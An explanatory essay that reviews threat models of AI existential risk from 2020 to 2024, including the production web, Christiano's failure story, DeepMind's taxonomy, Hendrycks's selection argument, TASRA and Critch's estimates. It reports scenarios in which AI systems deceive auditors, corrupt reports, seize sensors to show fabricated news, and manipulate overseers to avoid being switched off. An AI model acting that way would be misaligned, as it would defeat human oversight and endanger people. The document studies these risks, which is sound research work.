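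Clarke and colleagues also measured how far the answers lay from the mean. The average distance was 13 percentage points for the Superintelligence scenario and ranged from 9 to 18 across all six options. It would have been about 28 if respondents had split evenly into six groups, each certain of a different option. Respondents therefore disagreed a good deal, but not to the point of total polarisation. A quarter of respondents gave the Superintelligence scenario 5% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more.

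Most respondents had little confidence in their estimates. Their median confidence rating was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as they would be about the odds of a fair die). Someone that unsure might easily have given Part 1 10% one week and 20% the next, so small differences between scenarios carry almost no information.

There was also little sign that respondents split into a group favouring slow scenarios and a group favouring fast ones. When Rob Bensinger, who had run a separate survey on the overall level of risk, asked whether belief in one scenario went with belief in another, Clarke reported only weak correlations. Clarke added that the correlations might have been stronger if the survey had not asked people to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. That rule probably kept out some guesses, but it also means the averages for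 different scenarios may come from slightly different groups of people.

Scott Alexander, who had seen the unpublished full results, wrote in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* that respondents in governance worried somewhat more about war and misuse, while technical researchers worried somewhat more about failures to give AI the right goals. Reading from graphs, he estimated the difference as roughly 10% versus 15%. He had expected war and misuse to rank well above the other scenarios, because people could destroy themselves with AI before the stranger scenarios had time to happen.

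### The catch-all came first

"Other scenarios" had the highest median of the six options, at 20%. Some respondents described their scenarios, most of which had no public write-up. A few were variations on the three scenarios about misaligned AI, so part of the 20% arguably belonged elsewhere in the table.

Another part may have come from an unclear definition. A commenter on LessWrong pointed out that an existential catastrophe "due to AI" technically included a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-aligned AI would have prevented, had one been built. Clarke and colleagues had meant to include such cases but agreed that they should have said so. They guessed that most participants had not thought of this, though one respondent remembered being unsure whether to count such catastrophes. Anyone who did count them would have had to put them under "other", which would have reduced the shares of all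 five named scenarios even if that person's view of those scenarios had not changed.

Still, many researchers in 2020 already assigned a substantial part of the risk to "other", meaning scenarios that nobody had properly described. When gradual disempowerment was named in 2025, they could therefore have treated it as a risk they had already counted. Whether any of them did so would depend on what they had imagined under "other", since an outcome they had never considered may not have contributed to their estimate.

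### Why 69% had lowered their estimate for sudden takeover

Clarke and colleagues also asked whether respondents had changed their minds about the Superintelligence scenario since their first year in AI safety or governance. Of those who answered, 69% said they had lowered their probability for it. Of the survey's results, this comes closest to showing whether researchers give older threat models less credence when new ones appear.

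Clarke and colleagues suggested that respondents might now give relatively more probability to other scenarios "happening first". If so, respondents could have lowered their estimates without doubting the case for a sudden takeover, such as the claim that AI abilities will jump from roughly human to far beyond human in a short time. The timing fits, since almost all the alternatives had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. A researcher who joined the field in 2014 would have had few other detailed scenarios to consider. But critics were attacking the arguments for the Superintelligence scenario over the same period, and researchers convinced by the critics would also have lowered their estimates. The 69% must include some mixture of the two groups, and the published figure does not separate them. It also relies on people's memories of their earlier beliefs, and it gives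 the direction of the change without its size.

Even if the suggested explanation is entirely correct, we still can't tell from it whether the total risk rose. Suppose a respondent compared conditional shares, as in the main question, and their share for the Superintelligence scenario had fallen from 50% to 25%. The invented figures below show three ways this could happen, with absolute probabilities in the middle columns.

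| | Total risk | Superintelligence | All other scenarios | Superintelligence's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year in the field | 20% | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| August 2020, after addition | 40% | 10% | 30% | 25% |
| August 2020, after reallocation | 20% | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| August 2020, after growing more optimistic | 10% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 25% |

Sudden takeover's share of the person's worry falls in all three cases, but for different reasons. With addition, the person is as worried about a sudden takeover as before, and its share has halved only because their estimates of the other risks have grown. With reallocation, half of the original worry about sudden takeover has moved to other scenarios. In the last row, the person has become less worried about everything, and about sudden takeover most of all.

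Respondents may have had absolute probabilities in mind, but that wouldn't settle the question either. Someone might at first see sudden takeover as the only danger from AI, and give it a 10% chance if no other catastrophe comes first. If they then come to believe that a different AI catastrophe has a 20% chance of happening earlier, a sudden takeover is possible only in the remaining 80% of futures, so its probability falls to 8%. That is the reason Clarke and colleagues suggested for lower estimates, yet this person's total has risen from 10% to 28%.

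The survey collected totals for 2020, and Alexander reported a median of about 10%, with answers from 0.1% to 100%. But there were no matching figures from the respondents' first years in the field, so nobody can tell these cases apart. Alexander concluded that concerns had "diversified a lot", which the shares support. He misread the 10% figure when he wrote that people working on alignment mostly gave a probability of about 10% to human extinction from unaligned AI. The figure also covered wars, deliberate misuse and futures in which everyone survived.

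Later surveys have not filled the gap. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) still listed a lack of data on which scenarios experts find most plausible. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports a median of 25% among the 59 who agreed to share their answers. This is two and a half times the 2020 median, but the organisers had asked a different group, set an end date and left AI out of the question, so the increase cannot show that researchers had added a new risk to their totals. The organisers also asked for one figure covering both outcomes. One attendee put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that such a future might not be bad.

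## 2020 and 2021: harmful processes with no single responsible agent

In June 2020, Critch and Krueger (2020) explained in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* how humanity could lose even if each AI system serves its own user well enough. The survey that Clarke and colleagues sent out that August named no such scenario. Andrew Critch was then at the University of California, Berkeley, and David Krueger at the University of Montreal. They wrote for AI researchers and did not argue that a catastrophe was likely. ARCHES considers human extinction but not futures in which people survive but do badly, so it covers only the worst endings of what others later called gradual disempowerment.

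### Many owners and many systems

Critch and Krueger describe the use of AI as delegation and classify it by how many people delegate to how many systems. In "single/single" delegation, one person, or an institution united enough to act like a person, gives a task to one AI system. In "multi/multi" delegation, many people with different interests rely on many systems. Most technical research on catastrophic risk had dealt with single/single delegation.

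Critch and Krueger expected this simple arrangement to break down soon after it began to work, an expectation they called the "multiplicity thesis". Suppose a company builds an AI that runs a container port better than any human manager. Other ports want to buy copies, and rival developers build their own versions. The government wants some control over such an important system, and the company's founders start to disagree about how to use it.

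A system that works well for its owner can still do harm once many others like it are running. Critch and Krueger's example is the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which arose from the trading algorithms of competing firms. They feared larger accidents if algorithms came to act in more areas of life. They also found grounds for optimism in the 1987 agreement to ban the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which governments reached only 14 years after scientists discovered the problem. They did not decide which precedent was the better guide, but thought it wise to prepare for the worse one.

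A dangerous system can arise without anyone building it on purpose. In one scenario, a group runs an AI that manages online machine learning projects but lacks one key ability. Another group publishes an algorithm that supplies it. The AI finds the algorithm, and then nobody can stop it. Some members of each group may have seen the danger, but each group had its own reasons to carry on.

In the scenario closest to gradual disempowerment, AI-run companies replace human-run ones in finance and manufacturing, then in mining, oil and forestry, until together they can sustain and expand an economy without people. People then have nothing to offer in trade and lose their influence over the companies. Critch and Krueger thought such an economy would be hazardous to people by default, because humans need breathable air, clean water, food and a narrow range of temperatures, while machines can work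 under the sea or on Mars. People might survive if the leading companies agreed to look after them, but nobody would be responsible for making that happen.

ARCHES counts this whole economy as misaligned, even if every machine in it obeys its owner. It uses "AI system" for any collection of automated decision-makers, and calls an unstoppable system misaligned if people cannot survive it. Christiano's intent alignment concerns only one system and its operator, so every machine in such an economy could be aligned in his sense. Some of the later dispute comes from this difference in definitions.

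### The production web

In March 2021, Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* named the general pattern a robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP, which tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out its steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one walker, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people lead at different times. Someone who wants to keep one member away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's plan than to persuade that one person.

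The main example in the post is a story about companies, the "production web":

1. Software firms sell an AI assistant that recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can direct their staff by itself, and even settle disputes.
2. Companies that automate their management negotiate and act faster. The others fall behind, so they automate too, in some cases replacing the chief executive.
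3. Mostly automated companies in materials, construction, property and utilities trade with one another and with robotic manufacturers. Together they need nothing from companies outside the network. Within a few years most of them have retired all their human workers on generous terms.
4. Goods become very cheap. Human-run banks are too slow for the companies, which switch to digital currencies and leave regulators without records they can follow. Antitrust law is no help, because it asks whether consumers are worse off, and they seem to be doing very well.
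5. Board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' aims are harmful, their facilities are too well defended, and too necessary to daily life, for anyone to shut them down.
6. The companies no longer need to keep people happy. They gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen until nobody can survive.

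Critch then wrote three variations on the story, and all four versions end in extinction. In the second, companies automate engineering before management. In the third, banks automate to keep up and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom. Stricter countries eventually relax their rules or lose importance. The fourth version is much faster. Software organisations that trade in a new digital currency make deals with almost every major company within 150 days, and win over the public with free houses.

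They share a competitive pressure to produce, which Critch describes as a control loop, a mechanism that corrects deviations as a thermostat does with temperature. Suppose the directors of a steel company discover that its management AI is draining a river that supplies a city. They replace it with an AI that takes only a safe amount of water. The company now makes less steel at a higher cost, so its customers move to a competitor, which expands and drains the river. The same would have happened if the directors had closed the company. Saving the river requires changing what every steel company can gain by draining it, for example with a limit that binds them all.

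Critch still considered work on individual systems necessary. A historian could blame the extinction on the many agents that each played a part, or on the competition that pushed people out, and both accounts would be true, just as chemistry and biology can both describe a human body. The first account is a reason to give every agent a strong preference for human survival, and the second is a reason to make competition milder, which Critch also considered necessary. He thought some RAAPs could protect people, such as a market in which regulators compete to find better ways of controlling AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had already described risks that arise from a situation's structure, and Critch's main addition was the control loop, which explains why the situation might return after someone corrects it.

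It is unclear how strong the loop would be. One commenter objected that the story assumes companies always adopt the most efficient method. Large companies can stay inefficient for years, and customers may turn against a firm that lays off all its staff. These obstacles would slow the process and give governments more time, but they would not change its direction.

### Similar events with a different diagnosis

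That April, Christiano (2021) published *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which describes many of the same events. He had drafted it some months earlier, and Critch's post reminded him to release it. In the story, AI systems run factories, choose investments and design weapons. Few people understand the boom that follows, and governments fear that slowing down would leave them militarily irrelevant.

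In this story, people respond fairly well. They can no longer judge a factory design or an argument for an investment, so they judge their AI systems by results and learn from early mistakes what to fix. An AI financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report nonexistent revenue. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city after corrupting the messages that would have revealed its fall. Developers respond by penalising any result that is later found to be fraudulent, and they add more auditors, cameras and satellites. When criminals start using drones to kidnap and extort, new rules make attacks traceable, and cities become safe again.

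Each correction works, but other AI systems have to do more and more of the checking. Eventually the only way to find out whether a factory makes household goods or weapons is to ask an AI, and training has rewarded that AI for making sure no trouble is ever reported. Then the machines seize the sensors and data centres, replace the incoming data with images of perfect news, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. The long decline ends abruptly, as it does in Christiano's 2019 account of a slow failure.

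"Outer" in the title means that the training reward was wrong and the systems learned to pursue what it rewarded. They all seek outcomes that people will judge good in hindsight. Christiano told Critch in the comments that every machine in the story was misaligned, rather than trying to help people and failing because of how the machines interacted. Machines that pursued what people actually wanted would have reported the problem long before the end.

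The story was not his central forecast. In it, alignment was harder, society was more competent and the outcome was worse than he expected. He also thought a messier failure was likely, in which AI systems commit widespread fraud and institutions break down much earlier.

### Why would an aligned company harm its owners?

Critch and Christiano argued about the production web in the comments under Critch's post. The researcher Vanessa Kosoy had already objected that its AI systems were misaligned in the ordinary sense, because they did not serve their own users. Christiano agreed. He argued that a company whose AI was aligned with its shareholders would also automate, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as it could, but it would do so to benefit its shareholders, who need breathable air. He asked at what point such a company would start using its resources against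 them, and why its AI chief executive wouldn't explain to the board what was happening.

Critch replied with an account of how the conversations might stop even if the AI always followed its instructions. At first the AI chief executive meets the board regularly, which keeps it close to what the directors want but slows the company down. The directors tell it to act more often without asking. It warns them that its decisions will suit them less well, and they tell it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop, but the boards can't reach an agreement, partly because antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree on.

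Christiano thought this AI was plainly misaligned. If it keeps the board content while drifting further from what the directors really want, and does good things only when they can check, it is exactly what alignment research tries to prevent. An aligned AI would keep serving the directors' interests between meetings, so they would lose little by skipping one.

Part of the disagreement was about how strictly to define "aligned". Critch treated alignment as a matter of degree and warned against rounding "very nearly aligned" up to "aligned". If each of a million decisions has a 99.99% chance of being acceptable, the chance that all of them are is practically zero. Christiano was willing to talk about degrees of alignment, but said that the systems in the story were far from fully aligned because they had identified actions that would be much better for their owners and did not take them.

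Another commenter suggested that the explanation depended on how much effort the meetings would take. If a small team could correct the AI in a couple of days, it was only slightly misaligned, and competition explains why nobody corrected it. If correcting it took as much effort as training it, the problem was the AI itself. Critch's position requires checks that take little enough effort for the AI to count as nearly aligned, but enough for a company to lose business by making them. That could be true in a very fast market, where a delay of two days might lose every contract.

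They also disagreed about how strongly commercial incentives would push companies to solve alignment. Critch thought technology companies would work hard on it because they want products that do what they ask. He concluded that a new researcher could do more good by studying cooperation between companies and countries. Christiano answered that companies might settle for misaligned systems that passed every audit people could understand and kept the board happy.

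### A company that holds back

The steel company that spares the river is a test case for both diagnoses. How badly it does depends on how much slower it grows than its rivals. Christiano gave an example in which one investor reinvests 95% of their income and spends the rest on human needs, while everyone else reinvests 99%. He estimated that the investor's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If growth is proportional to reinvestment, the share falls by a little under a third. The table applies the same calculation to a company that starts equal to its rivals and grows more slowly while they grow 10,000-fold.

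| Company's growth rate, compared with its rivals' | How much it grows | Its final size, compared with theirs |
|---|---|---|
| 96% (Christiano's example) | about 6,900-fold | 69% |
| 90% | about 4,000-fold | 40% |
| 50% | 100-fold | 1% |

If the company holds back only by spending some of its profits on people, it belongs in the top row, and Christiano is right that competition would take an extremely long time to destroy it. He added that taxes already move far more money from people who save a lot to people who save little. If the company holds back by waiting for human approval, it might end up in the bottom row. Its owners would still be a hundred times richer than before but have very little say in an economy that their rivals dominate. Christiano would blame the AI for needing so much supervision, while Critch would blame the rivals for forcing the company to choose between supervision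 and its place in the market.

Neither calculation protects the river, because even with a perfectly aligned AI, the company can't save it alone when a rival with an equally obedient AI can take the water. Another commenter argued that a company can raise its share price by poisoning the place where its shareholders live, so an AI that faithfully raises the share price may leave them worse off. This part of the steel company's problem supports Critch, because the harm comes from each company's incentives.

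Carl Shulman, who had questioned how long the slow phase in Christiano's 2019 account could last, argued that aligned AI would help with this part too. Honest AI advisers would tell every government that the present course would kill its leaders along with everyone else. Only a few governments would need to act, because by his figures the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced over $40 trillion a year and China over $14 trillion, in a world economy of more than $130 trillion. These governments already regulate companies for much less serious reasons, and have avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. Shulman thought they might still knowingly take enormous risks, but probably wouldn't.

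Critch described a scenario in which two powers both want to preserve human values, but a business culture that puts efficiency first develops in one of them. The culture makes that country slightly more productive each year, and no single step is big enough to make the two governments negotiate. By the time the country's leaders see the danger, they are too weak to suppress the culture, and the other power has to copy it to keep up. The AI does what its users want throughout, but some of those users care little about whether humanity survives.

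Christiano asked why the efficient culture would win, since people who care about human flourishing can also invest to gain influence. Critch answered that the easiest way to invest would often be to fund or imitate the efficient companies, which would make them stronger. Critch's answer explains how an existing advantage could spread but, as Christiano pointed out, it doesn't explain where the advantage came from.

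Shulman seems to have the stronger argument about extinction, because every government has an overwhelming reason to prevent it once it believes the warning. His case is weaker for a loss of influence that kills nobody. A government may accept a little less control each year in return for growth, even if an honest adviser describes the bargain accurately. Writers returned to this version of the question in 2025 and 2026.

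Another commenter tried to show how AI that was aligned but not very competent could cause a catastrophe. The scenario adapts another of Critch's stories, in which two countries threaten each other with automatic retaliation. In the commenter's version, military AI systems recommend the threats to their leaders in good faith because they overestimate their bargaining skill, and a conflict then escalates too fast for anyone to stop it. These systems would count as intent-aligned, like the assistant who buys the wrong fruit. Shulman doubted that leaders would irreversibly hand over such decisions to systems that were so bad at predicting war.

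### Where the scenario belongs in an estimate

Christiano said in the comments that intent alignment would be enough to prevent the production web, although he believed AI posed many other existential risks. If he is right, a forecaster who has already estimated the risk from misaligned AI should add nothing for the production web. In an interview that December on Filan's podcast about AI safety research (Filan, 2021), he estimated that failures of alignment made the future 10% to 20% worse in expectation. This is an average loss rather than a probability of doom. A 10% chance of losing all of the future's value and a 20% chance of losing half of it would both count as 10%.

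Christiano's figure of 10% to 20% includes a slow loss of control to misaligned systems, but not a slow distortion of human values by systems that behave as intended. When Filan asked what failure would look like, Christiano said that by default he pictured humanity gradually losing control of the world. He compared humanity to someone who is very rich on paper but whose instructions have no effect, and who can't find out whom to hold responsible. He expected the loss to be gradual because he did not expect people to resist very hard. If they did, it could look more like a violent conflict. He listed separately the danger that people might come to want the wrong things once machines did most of the thinking.

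Critch thought some of the risk from the production web would remain even after developers had solved alignment. In his argument with Shulman, he gave at least a 10% chance that, this century, two or more cultures would compete to relax their control over technology until humanity died out against its will. He gave at most about a 3% chance that a single power would take over the world. He said both estimates had fallen a good deal over the previous three years because computer scientists had become more willing to discuss the harms of their work and governments were pressing to regulate the industry. He did not give the earlier figures, but since both had fallen, he had not simply shifted probability from takeover to competition.

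Critch's 10% does not measure the risk that would remain if alignment succeeded. Shulman also saw a substantial chance of a catastrophe involving AI from several companies or countries, but he expected reasonably good alignment to remove the great majority of that risk. People who accept Critch's 10% could therefore still disagree about whether to add it to an existing estimate of misalignment risk.

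A hypothetical forecaster gives a 40% chance that developers fail to solve alignment, and thinks a production web would destroy humanity in a quarter of those futures. That is 10 percentage points, which an estimate of misalignment risk should already include. In the other 60% of futures, Christiano's diagnosis implies a risk close to zero. If the forecaster sides with Critch and thinks competition would still destroy humanity in a tenth of them, that adds 6 points. The total probability that a production web destroys humanity is then 16%, but adding all 16 points to the misalignment estimate would count 10 of them twice.

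Rohin Shah thought both stories needed failures of both alignment and coordination, and that neither story would remain very plausible if people fixed one of the two. Critch agreed, but he expected companies to deploy AI once it was reliable enough to give its owners an advantage over their competitors, without waiting for alignment good enough to protect humanity. The 6 points the forecaster adds should therefore be larger if "solve alignment" means AI that is good enough to sell, and smaller if it means AI that keeps serving its owners' interests when nobody is checking.

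## 2022 to 2024: classifications and the first separate estimate

From 2022 to 2024, researchers published several classifications of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe. Slow loss of control had no common name yet, and each classification put it in a different place. The placement affects risk estimates because a forecaster who counts slow loss of control as part of misaligned AI will see no reason to add more risk for it. In October 2024, Andrew Critch published the first estimate that gave it a separate share of the total risk.

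### DeepMind's two causes and two paths

In November 2022, eight safety researchers at the AI company DeepMind published two posts. *Threat Model Literature Review* (Kenton, Shah and colleagues, 2022) summarised ten threat models in which misaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe. The other, *Clarifying AI X-risk*, classified them by technical cause and by the path from that cause to catastrophe.

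The two technical causes were specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation. In specification gaming, the feedback during training is bad, meaning it does not reward exactly what a competent and well-motivated AI would do. For example, a police AI might be rewarded for reducing complaints, however it does so. In goal misgeneralisation, the feedback is good but the system learns the wrong goal from it, and this shows only in new situations. For example, a police AI might train entirely on cases where the only way to lower the crime figures was to lower crime. If it then works in a city where it can alter the figures, it may do so because the goal it learned was to lower the figures.

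There were also two paths. In misaligned power-seeking, a system gathers power because it helps achieve a goal the system's designers did not intend. In the "interaction of multiple systems", the danger comes from complicated interactions between systems that people depend on heavily and cannot easily stop or replace. Kenton and colleagues expected many AI systems to exist in any realistic scenario, so they did not use the number of systems to tell the paths apart.

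| Path to catastrophe | Specification gaming | Both causes | Goal misgeneralisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned power-seeking | 1 threat model | 5 | 2 |
| Interaction of multiple systems | 2 | none found | none found |

The bottom row contains two threat models, Part I of Christiano's 2019 post and Critch's production web. Part II of Christiano's post is among the five in the top row. Both DeepMind posts use this arrangement, which separates the slow decline Christiano described from the collapse he thought might end it. Christiano later called catastrophic versions of Part I a kind of misaligned power-seeking, which would put both parts in the top row.

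The table also classes the production web as a failure of alignment, as Christiano did in his argument with Critch, although the review notes Critch's view that the central problem was a failure to cooperate on alignment. The table has no place for a slow loss of control to obedient AI. The researchers considered only threat models whose main source of risk was technical, and set aside those that depend on people making poor decisions about how to use AI. They said they had not analysed the bottom row much, and marked its two empty cells as possible gaps in the literature.

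They then asked one another which threat model would most likely be responsible if misaligned AI caused an existential catastrophe, and agreed on power-seeking. In their version, developers train a large model on human ratings, and it learns to plan towards a goal nobody intended. It hides this from the developers, and the important decision-makers do not understand the warning signs. Like the answers to the 2020 survey, this was a judgement about each threat model's share of the risk, not about how likely a catastrophe was.

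A reader objected in the comments that Part I was more plausible because it needed fewer assumptions. Training on human ratings already rewards answers that mislead the raters, whether or not the system plans to gain power. One of the eight, speaking only for themself, replied that the odds were perhaps 20 to 1, or about 95%, that a misalignment catastrophe would involve explicit deception. The remaining 5% is not an estimate for slow scenarios, because a police AI that knowingly hid its failures for twenty years would count towards the 95%.

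DeepMind's later scheme, in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), made more room for such risks by dividing severe risks from advanced AI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Allan Dafoe, who had helped propose the structural perspective in 2019, was a co-author. But the technical work in the paper dealt with misuse and misalignment.

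### Selection for selfish systems

Christiano and Critch had both relied on competition to explain why people would hand over control. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that competition would also shape the character of the AI systems that received it. Dan Hendrycks works at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco. He started from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection:

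- **Variation:** individuals differ from one another.
- **Retention:** later individuals resemble earlier ones.
- **Differential fitness:** some variants spread faster than others.

None of these three conditions requires genes. Hendrycks expected AI to meet them all because companies will use many different AI systems, developers build new systems from old ones, and customers copy whatever works for their competitors.

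Hendrycks argued that the systems that spread best would tend to be selfish, meaning that they spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. For example, the lancet liver fluke, a parasite, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal eats the ant and becomes the fluke's next host. The fluke does this without any malice towards the ant. In his main example from business, one company tells its AI never to break the law, and a less careful one tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI can do everything the first can, and has extra options whenever a crime would be profitable and go unnoticed. It will usually earn more, so other companies copy it.

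The speed of this process depends on how quickly one generation of AI replaces another. In an invented example, if 1% of the AI systems in use are willing to break the law in secret, and they spread 10% faster per generation than the rest, they become the majority after about 49 generations. That takes about half a century at one generation a year, which leaves plenty of time to notice, but less than a year at one generation a week. Hendrycks thought that AI generations could eventually last only minutes.

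In his account, people give up control in small steps. At first they check everything the AI produces, but after months without a correction, they save money by no longer checking. After a year of giving its AI detailed instructions for writing advertisements, a company finds that it can just ask for a new campaign. To carry out such open-ended requests, the AI needs access to bank accounts, authority over other AI systems and the power to hire and fire. Later, AI systems design their successors, and people lose their influence over what those successors will be like.

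Hendrycks compared chess programs as evidence that competition already erodes safety. Engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. AlphaZero taught itself to play far better, but nobody can read its reasoning that way. Large language models then acquired abilities that their developers had not predicted. This history shows that developers will accept systems they understand less to get better performance. But the argument depends on deceptive or power-seeking systems spreading faster, which this history doesn't show.

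The definition of selfishness causes a related problem. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, counts an AI as selfish if it automates a task and leaves people without jobs, even if it has no concept of a human. By that standard, a spreadsheet that replaces a bookkeeper is selfish. Markets almost certainly favour this kind of selfishness, but it need not lead to catastrophe. Hendrycks connected the mild sense to the dangerous one by observing that customers buy products that seem useful. An AI that knows more than its owner can seem useful without being useful. How much selection favours harmful systems would then depend on how well owners and regulators can check them. Hendrycks also accepted that unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competition that drives selection.

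His scenario has elements of both gradual and sudden loss of control. It begins with ordinary business decisions and ends with AI systems that manipulate their overseers to avoid being switched off. It also doesn't depend on developers failing at alignment in Christiano's sense, because the AI that avoids getting caught is doing what its company asked.

### Sorting by who is responsible

In June 2023, Critch and Russell's *TASRA* classified harms to whole societies by who was responsible for them. Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. The classification is a series of questions, modelled on the fault trees that safety engineers use to check that they have covered every way a machine can fail.

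| Question | Type of harm if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is one unified group mainly accountable for creating the technology? | 1. Diffusion of responsibility |
| Did its creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | 2. Bigger than expected |
| Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | 3. Worse than expected |
| Did they intend it to harm anyone? | 4. Wilful indifference |
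| Were they mainly acting for a state? | 5. Criminal weaponisation |

If every answer is yes, the harm belongs to a sixth type, state weaponisation. The types form a partition because any case gets exactly one answer to each question. Critch and Russell pointed out that a partition isn't necessarily useful, since harms could also be partitioned by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month. They classified harms by accountability because it suggests who could have prevented them.

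Their first story about diffuse responsibility is small in scale. Scientists release a free program that predicts people's behaviour from public information, and employers use it to check which applicants are likely to be arrested within a year. Innocent people who resemble past offenders can't find work, and some begin to steal. Police use the same program to choose whom to investigate. News of the arrests spreads on social media and becomes data that reinforces the program's predictions about such people. The whole group loses its economic and legal standing, though no single employer, police force or scientist caused the cycle.

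Critch and Russell claimed that all of humanity could become "similarly disempowered", and retold the production web story to show how. They attributed the gradual handover to two competitive pressures. Institutions automate to work faster, and they prefer to trade with other automated institutions because those deals close sooner. Companies that only automated internally would still need human suppliers and customers, but the preference for fast trading partners gradually cuts those people out. Critch and Russell compared the result to ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else and end up guarding the trees. A society that depends on its AI industry for survival may be unable to shut it down even when it does harm.

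This version of the story allows a better ending than the ones Critch wrote in 2021. People might shut the companies down, though doing so would cause decades of economic disruption and possibly famine. In the worse endings, people fight a war against the companies or die before they can organise one. To prevent this, Critch and Russell proposed institutions that would monitor the "algorithmic economy" as a whole and regularly assess whether humanity could still stop or redirect it.

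This scheme has no separate type for gradual loss of control. In another of the stories, a company sells AI that helps governments negotiate. The software learns to settle small disputes in ways that please officials, while the agreements grow so complex that no government can manage its foreign affairs without it. Trade declines, wars become more frequent, and no country can negotiate its way out. This is a slow loss of state capacity, but it counts as "worse than expected" because one well-meaning company built the product. The types do not separate outcomes either. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that TASRA does not explicitly consider the killing of everyone. A forecaster could give a probability to each of the six types and still have no figure for either extinction or gradual disempowerment.

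### Small harms that build up to a collapse

In January 2024 Kasirzadeh proposed classifying existential catastrophes from AI by how they unfold. Under the "decisive" hypothesis, the catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, usually caused by a superintelligent system. Under the "accumulative" hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's resilience until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

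The two hypotheses differ at each stage. A decisive catastrophe has one source, which can reach almost every part of the economy and grows stronger with every resource it takes. An accumulative catastrophe has many sources, such as trading programs, surveillance systems and tools for making fake videos. Each damages only the institutions it touches, and the danger comes from how the damage combines.

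Kasirzadeh illustrated this with a story set in 2040. Fake material has made public debate nearly impossible, household devices are easy to hack, and surveillance has destroyed trust in governments. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents, causing market crashes and riots. Years of disinformation have left people unwilling to believe official instructions, so attempts to restore order fail. Errors in medical and communication systems, which staff could once correct, now spread. Governments are too busy at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

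The argument was also meant to connect two groups that often treated their concerns as unrelated. Kasirzadeh cites a 2023 television interview in which Geoffrey Hinton said his worries differed from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious". If manipulation, surveillance and job losses can add up to a collapse, Hinton's contrast is too sharp. Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, later drew on the distinction to argue for a wider view of the mechanisms that could cause an existential catastrophe.

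The last step is the hardest to defend, because civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, and gives the COVID-19 pandemic as an example of a local crisis that quickly became global. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread everywhere, but economies and supply chains largely recovered, so it is poor evidence that the damage would be permanent. Kasirzadeh proposes computer simulations to test and refine the hypothesis.

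Accumulative risk and gradual disempowerment both build up slowly, but they affect institutions differently. In the 2040 story, institutions weaken until they break, and afterwards neither people nor machines run a working world economy. In gradual disempowerment, institutions may work better every year while people have less and less say in what those institutions do, and no trigger is necessary. Frequent blackouts and market crashes would be a warning of accumulative risk, while a warning of gradual disempowerment might be a smoothly run country whose ministers had stopped overruling their AI advisers. Some remedies for one risk would worsen the other. For example, giving a more reliable AI full control of the power grid would make a blackout less likely but make people more dependent on AI.

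Some futures involve both a long build-up and a trigger. In the 2040 story, most workers have lost much of their economic influence before the lights go out. Part II of Christiano's post follows the same pattern, though it ends with AI systems in control.

### Critch's 35% and 50%

In 2021, Critch gave at least a 10% chance that competing cultures would destroy humanity, but did not say how much of that risk would remain if developers solved alignment. *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (Critch, 2024), a post addressed mainly to the effective altruism movement, gave separate estimates for two routes to human extinction. Both routes depend on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work. Critch gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive by the end of 2029.

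| Route to extinction | Probability | Share in the main period | Last people die |
|---|---|---|---|
| People lose control of one of the first few AGI systems | about 35% | 28%, between October 2024 and 2030 | before 2040 |
| People gradually cede control of the Earth to AGI after its development | an additional 50% | 40%, between 2030 and 2040 | between 2040 and 2050 |
| Either | about 85% | | |

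The main periods mark when extinction becomes unavoidable, which may be years before anyone dies of it. Critch assigned 80% of each risk to its period. The share for 2030 to 2040 is 40% in the post and in the 2025 paper that named gradual disempowerment, but 44% in a comment where Critch quoted the passage. The right figure is almost certainly 40%, because that is 80% of 50%. Critch changed the post's title and opening after publication, so the comment may quote an earlier draft.

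Critch called the slower process "industrial dehumanisation". As in the production web, the industries that machines need come to sustain an economy without people. Farming, health care and education shrink because they serve people but not machines. People then die from pollution, exhausted resources, war or a combination of these.

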